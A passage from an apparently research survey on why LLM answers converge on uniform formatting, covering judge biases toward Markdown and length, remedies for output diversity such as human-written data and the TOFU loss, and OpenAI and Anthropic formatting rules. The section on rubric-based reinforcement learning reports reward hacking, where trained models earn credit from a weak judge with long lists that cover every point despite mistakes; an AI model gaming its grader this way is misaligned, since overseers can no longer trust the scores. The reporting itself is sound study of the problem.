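The simplest remedies change the judge's instructions. Soumik compared several, including asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, and combining reasoning with a scoring rubric and showing the answers in both orders. Yin and colleagues tried warning the judge about formatting, and having it critique its first verdict for bias before deciding again. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) instead describes a way to correct the results for differences in length, and tests it by comparing AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

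| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Markdown bias, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Markdown bias, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Reasoning, rubric and both orders | Markdown bias, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Warning about formatting | Accuracy on formatted wrong answers, Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Critique of the first verdict | Accuracy on formatted wrong answers, Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 95.6% |
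| Length control | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown, but most of it remained. The warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy for all three of Yin and colleagues' judges, while the critique raised it for all three but required extra calls to the model.

Agreement with people is a poor test for bias. The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, even though Claude's bias towards Markdown also rose. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes a similar point by showing that methods that do not measure the quality under test still matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

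Length control raised proprietary models in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that developers of open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. But how well it worked depends partly on how success is defined, because Chatbot Arena's voters favour long answers too. Length bias may be less of a problem now. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges under one set of instructions. However, Soumik found a bias of 0.44 in Llama 3.3 70B when the longer answer was mostly filler, so the measured bias depends heavily on the test.

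Soumik also recommends putting both answers in the same format before judging, but doesn't measure the effect. Removing the Markdown bullets and bold text from the second basil answer would still leave an introduction, two labelled causes and a summary. Removing Markdown would also prevent the judge from seeing structure that a user had asked for, such as a table or numbered steps.

When questions have checkable answers, developers can avoid relying on the judge's preferences. For open questions, they can give the judge a list of specific points to check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on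 medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The better judge solved only part of the problem. The three checking models rated the trained model's answers higher when they used the list of points, but rated the original model's higher without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the points rewarded an answer for including something, so an answer written as a long list covering everything could score well even if it contained mistakes.

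## Attempts to restore variety: human-written data, changed training and formatting rules

Model-written demonstrations and preference optimization can both make an assistant's answers less varied, so training on human writing might restore variety. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, using the tasks of writing maths practice problems and commenting on passages in students' essays. They compared the output of six models with 1,477 problems from a school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers.

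With an ordinary prompt, every model was more repetitive than the human authors. Embedding similarity was 41% to 112% higher for the maths problems and 27% to 50% higher for the comments. The comparison of comments was between one model at a time and 61 teachers, so it can't show that a model varies less than a single teacher does. It does suggest that students could get less varied comments if many teachers relied on the same model.

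### Prompts for variety and training on human writing

Tan and colleagues tried four ways to close the gap:

- **Verbalized sampling:** The prompt asks for 20 possible responses in one reply, each with an estimate of its probability.
- **Negatively correlated sampling:** The prompt asks for 20 responses in one reply that represent "diverse instructional values", so that each differs from the others.
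- **SFT:** The model trains on human-written problems or comments from about half of the maths units and writing assignments. The researchers test it on the rest.
- **DPO:** In every training pair, the human-written response is the preferred one and a model's response is the rejected one.

The two prompting methods have an advantage over asking the same question in 20 separate conversations, because a model that writes all its responses in one reply can take account of the earlier ones.

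The printed scores show how much of the original gap remained. For a given measure of similarity S, the remaining share is

$$\frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{human}}}{S_{\text{ordinary prompt}} - S_{\text{human}}}$$

For GPT-5.2's maths problems, verbalized sampling lowered embedding similarity from 0.651 to 0.391, compared with a human level of 0.347. This left about 14% of the original gap between GPT-5.2 and humans (0.044/0.304). A figure above 100% means that the method made responses more alike.

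| Model and task | Verbalized sampling | Negatively correlated sampling | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maths | 14% | 18% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2, comments | 57% | 58% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, maths | None | None | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comments | 74% | 62% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 46% | 91% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comments | 106% | 99% | 34% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, maths | 19% | 41% | 57% | 47% |
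| Qwen 2.5 7B, comments | 111% | 108% | 5% | 88% |

Prompting worked well for maths problems, especially with the two commercial models, but did not improve the small models' comments. SFT on teachers' writing worked best for those comments. Averaged over both tasks, the two small models' responses were 64% more similar to one another than human responses were with an ordinary prompt, about 30% more similar after SFT, and 38% more similar after DPO.

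Tan and colleagues write that the commercial models stayed 27% more similar than human authors after the prompts for variety. But the scores they report average about 14% above the human level, so the remaining gap may be smaller than they state.

The result also depends on the measure. Supervised fine-tuning nearly closed Qwen's gap on comments when measured with embeddings, but 70% of the gap remained when measured with Self-BLEU, which tracks shared wording.

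### New numbers in the same exercise

A maths problem can look new just because it has different names and numbers. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced these details with labels such as "whole number" and measured similarity again. For the commercial models, this removed 25% to 51% of the improvement in Self-BLEU on maths problems.

Claude Sonnet 5 also classified each problem by what students had to do. About 49% of the human-written problems required a calculation, compared with 81% of the models' problems with an ordinary prompt and 64% with the prompts for variety. Problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations stayed rare. The share of problems that required students to calculate or construct something was 96% both before and after SFT or DPO.

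Questions appeared in 27% of the teachers' comments used for SFT but in 41.5% of the trained models' comments. Pure imitation would have kept the share near 27%, although the test essays may have called for more questions. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did, and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?".

Some of the added variety came with lower quality. After SFT, the share of accurate comments fell from 88% to about 75% for Llama and from 82% to about 75% for Qwen, the two small models. After DPO, the share of Llama's maths problems that were solvable fell from 93% to 76%. The two commercial models stayed above 98% on every quality check, whichever prompt they received.

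These checks may favour the way models write, though. Only 89% of the teachers' comments passed the accuracy check, compared with 100% of GPT-5.2's. Tan and colleagues reviewed the rejected human comments and found that some were invalid. But the model judges had also rejected short, legitimate corrections and friendly praise, which were both less common in the models' comments.

DPO probably did less for the comments because the task was too easy. The training loss collapsed almost at once, since style alone was enough to distinguish a teacher's comment from a model's. A model can learn that distinction without learning to vary its comments. Tan and colleagues also mention DivPO, a form of DPO that rewards variety directly by favoring rare responses over common ones, but they didn't test it.

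These results don't measure layout, because the models had to return either the text of one problem or a set of comments in JSON, a rigid data format, and so had little chance to choose between paragraphs and lists. The study is evidence that human demonstrations can restore some variety in wording but do much less to widen the range of tasks a model sets.

### A loss that favours rare patterns

Developers could instead keep their demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety to two effects of SFT. The model neglects rare patterns in the demonstrations, which they call ignorance, and loses some of what it learned in pretraining, which they call forgetting.

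Their remedy, TOFU (Tempered Focal loss), combines two existing methods. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TOFU}} = -g(p)\,\beta \log p^{(\beta)}$$

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

Here p^(β) is the probability the token would have at temperature β, where β is between 0 and 1. The weight g(p) comes from focal loss, a method from computer vision, and γ controls how strongly the weight favours tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

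The lower temperature is meant to limit forgetting. It raises the computed probability of a likely token during training, so training stops pushing that token up sooner and the alternatives keep more of their probability. The weight g(p) is meant to limit ignorance by reducing the training signal from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a model choosing between a list and a paragraph currently gives the list a probability of 80%, with β = 0.5 and γ = 2. The table shows how strongly one demonstration pushes the raw score of the layout it uses.

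| Layout in the demonstration | Probability before training on it | Push in ordinary SFT | Push with TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 80% | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Paragraph | 20% | 0.80 | 1.09 |

In a simplified case where 80% of the demonstrations use a list, ordinary SFT trains the model toward using lists 80% of the time, while TOFU at these settings trains it toward about 59%. The minority layout therefore becomes more common than it is in the demonstrations, but TOFU can't supply a layout that the model never learned.

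Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six general models on the Alpaca demonstrations and measured Self-BLEU on story continuations and short prompts. A model judge rated quality from 0 to 5. The results for Mistral 12B are typical.

| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
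| Ordinary SFT | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss alone | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| Lower temperature alone (GEM) | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR, a rival method | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU undid 88% of the increase in overlap on stories and 73% of the increase on short prompts, while lowering quality by 0.2 points. Its answers overlapped less than those from ordinary SFT, focal loss or GEM in all six models. λ-PR produced by far the most varied answers but also the worst, and the entropy bonus that Mahapatra tried during pretraining likewise produced a high diversity score but poor text.

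The two partial methods each helped, which supports ignorance and forgetting as the explanation. But the Alpaca demonstrations were written by a model, so part of the narrowing after ordinary SFT may be accurate imitation of uniform data. Repeating the test with varied human demonstrations would show how much of the problem comes from the loss function.

Increasing variety can also make any single answer less likely to be correct. On grade-school maths, TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved in at least one of several attempts from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the average success rate of a single attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%. In most of the other maths comparisons, the average fell by less than three percentage points.

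Klypa and Cherednichenko measure wording and meaning but don't count lists or headings, so the 59% in the example is an untested prediction about layout. They also leave open what happens in later training. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models ended up with almost the same diversity despite different demonstrations, so preference optimization could remove much of the diversity TOFU preserves.

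### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A company can also tell its model how to format answers. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) makes Markdown the default for text, with a separate notation for mathematics. The formatting guideline allows headings, bold text and tables but doesn't explain when an answer needs them.

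Other guidelines in the Spec discourage parts of the familiar pattern, including redundant text, excessive hedging and repeating substantial parts of the user's request. But OpenAI also wants thorough and detailed answers, which leave more room for headings and lists.

OpenAI has since announced changes to how its models lay out responses, rather than to these rules. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teasing phrases such as "If you want…", and a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI gives no figures for either change. Its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions of the Spec mention no new rule on lists or headings, although both revisions included small edits that OpenAI doesn't describe.

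Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec as a whole. They used 596 prompts to test 225 specific points and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. They don't discuss a separate rate for formatting. Such a rate would be a poor measure of variety, because an answer can follow the Markdown rule with or without a list.

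Anthropic has given Claude much more specific rules about lists in the system prompts for its consumer apps. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes current and past versions of these prompts, but not the prompts for Claude Code and Cowork.

| Prompt | When Claude should use lists |
|---|---|
| 2025 version | In reports and explanations, only if the user asks for a list or ranking |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The same for reports and explanations. Elsewhere, only if asked or if lists are essential for clarity |
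| Fable 5.1, by September 2026 | If asked, or if they help with clarity. No formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | If asked, or if they help with clarity |

The 2025 wording comes from Anthropic's *System prompts*. In June, Anthropic still wanted explanations in prose that "should never include bullets, numbered lists, or excessive bolded text anywhere". That rule appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that prints the prompt in English. Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) compared that prompt with a copy of its successor and found the looser rule. The prompts are for different models, so the changes may reflect each model's tendencies as well as a change of policy.

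By November, Anthropic had moved some of its attention from layout to wording. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic includes the looser rule on lists but also tells Claude to write plainly and avoid "not X, but Y" framing, asides between dashes and stock phrases such as "worth noting". It also tells Claude that in most cases it should not quote or paraphrase the user's message, which discourages restating the question. Anthropic publishes the prompts without figures on how often Claude follows them.

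### Whether a ban on lists adds variety

Breunig thinks the ban on lists partly backfired. He describes Fable 5 and Opus 5 as writing "in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", with curt points in dense paragraphs. This is one reader's impression, and he attributes the style only partly to the system prompt.

The June prompt also includes a pattern to copy. It suggests that a list inside a paragraph can read "some things include: x, y, and z". Applied to the basil question, the pattern gives "Common causes include overwatering and too little light", which removes the bullets but still leaves out which cause is more likely. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar on a similar problem, that examples in prompts "tend to constrain" the company's newest models.

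A ban on lists can reduce variety even if the model follows it perfectly, because list use varies most when half of all answers have a list.

| Answers with a list | Chance that two random answers differ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 9.5% |

A formatting rule that cuts lists from 80% of answers to 50% makes layouts more varied, but one that cuts them to 5% makes layouts even more uniform than before, because nearly every answer would then have no list.

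Anthropic's looser rule could produce a different kind of variety, because it ties the layout to the content. If Claude always used a list for a recipe and never for a condolence message, a user who asked for both would see two layouts, but someone who asked for the same recipe ten times would see a list every time. This intra-model repetition seems harmless, and most people would probably prefer it to a random layout.

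Different rules at OpenAI and Anthropic may also make the two companies' assistants less alike, even if each one's own answers become more uniform.

Researchers could easily test the effect of these rules because the prompts are public. They could give one Claude model the same questions with the June rule, with the looser rule and with neither, then count the lists, the headings and the separate points in each paragraph. The last count would show whether a rule changed how the model organized its answers or only removed the bullets.

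### What uniform layouts are good for

Some users need the same layout every time. A manager who gets a weekly summary can find the budget faster if it is always under the same heading, and software may fail to read an answer in an unexpected format. Lists may also be easier to scan, which is a reason to prefer Anthropic's looser rule to its ban.

Tests also give developers a reason to keep a model's layout uniform. For the maths results, Klypa and Cherednichenko's software checked only the answer that the model had put in a box, so a correct answer in the last sentence of a paragraph would have counted as wrong. Gudibande and colleagues' student models had a similar problem with a factual test that accepted only exact matches. A model trained to vary its layout may therefore score lower even if it is just as accurate.

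For maths, the developer can avoid most of this loss by varying the explanation and keeping only the final line in a fixed format. Open questions are harder because the people and models that score the answers may rate lists higher.
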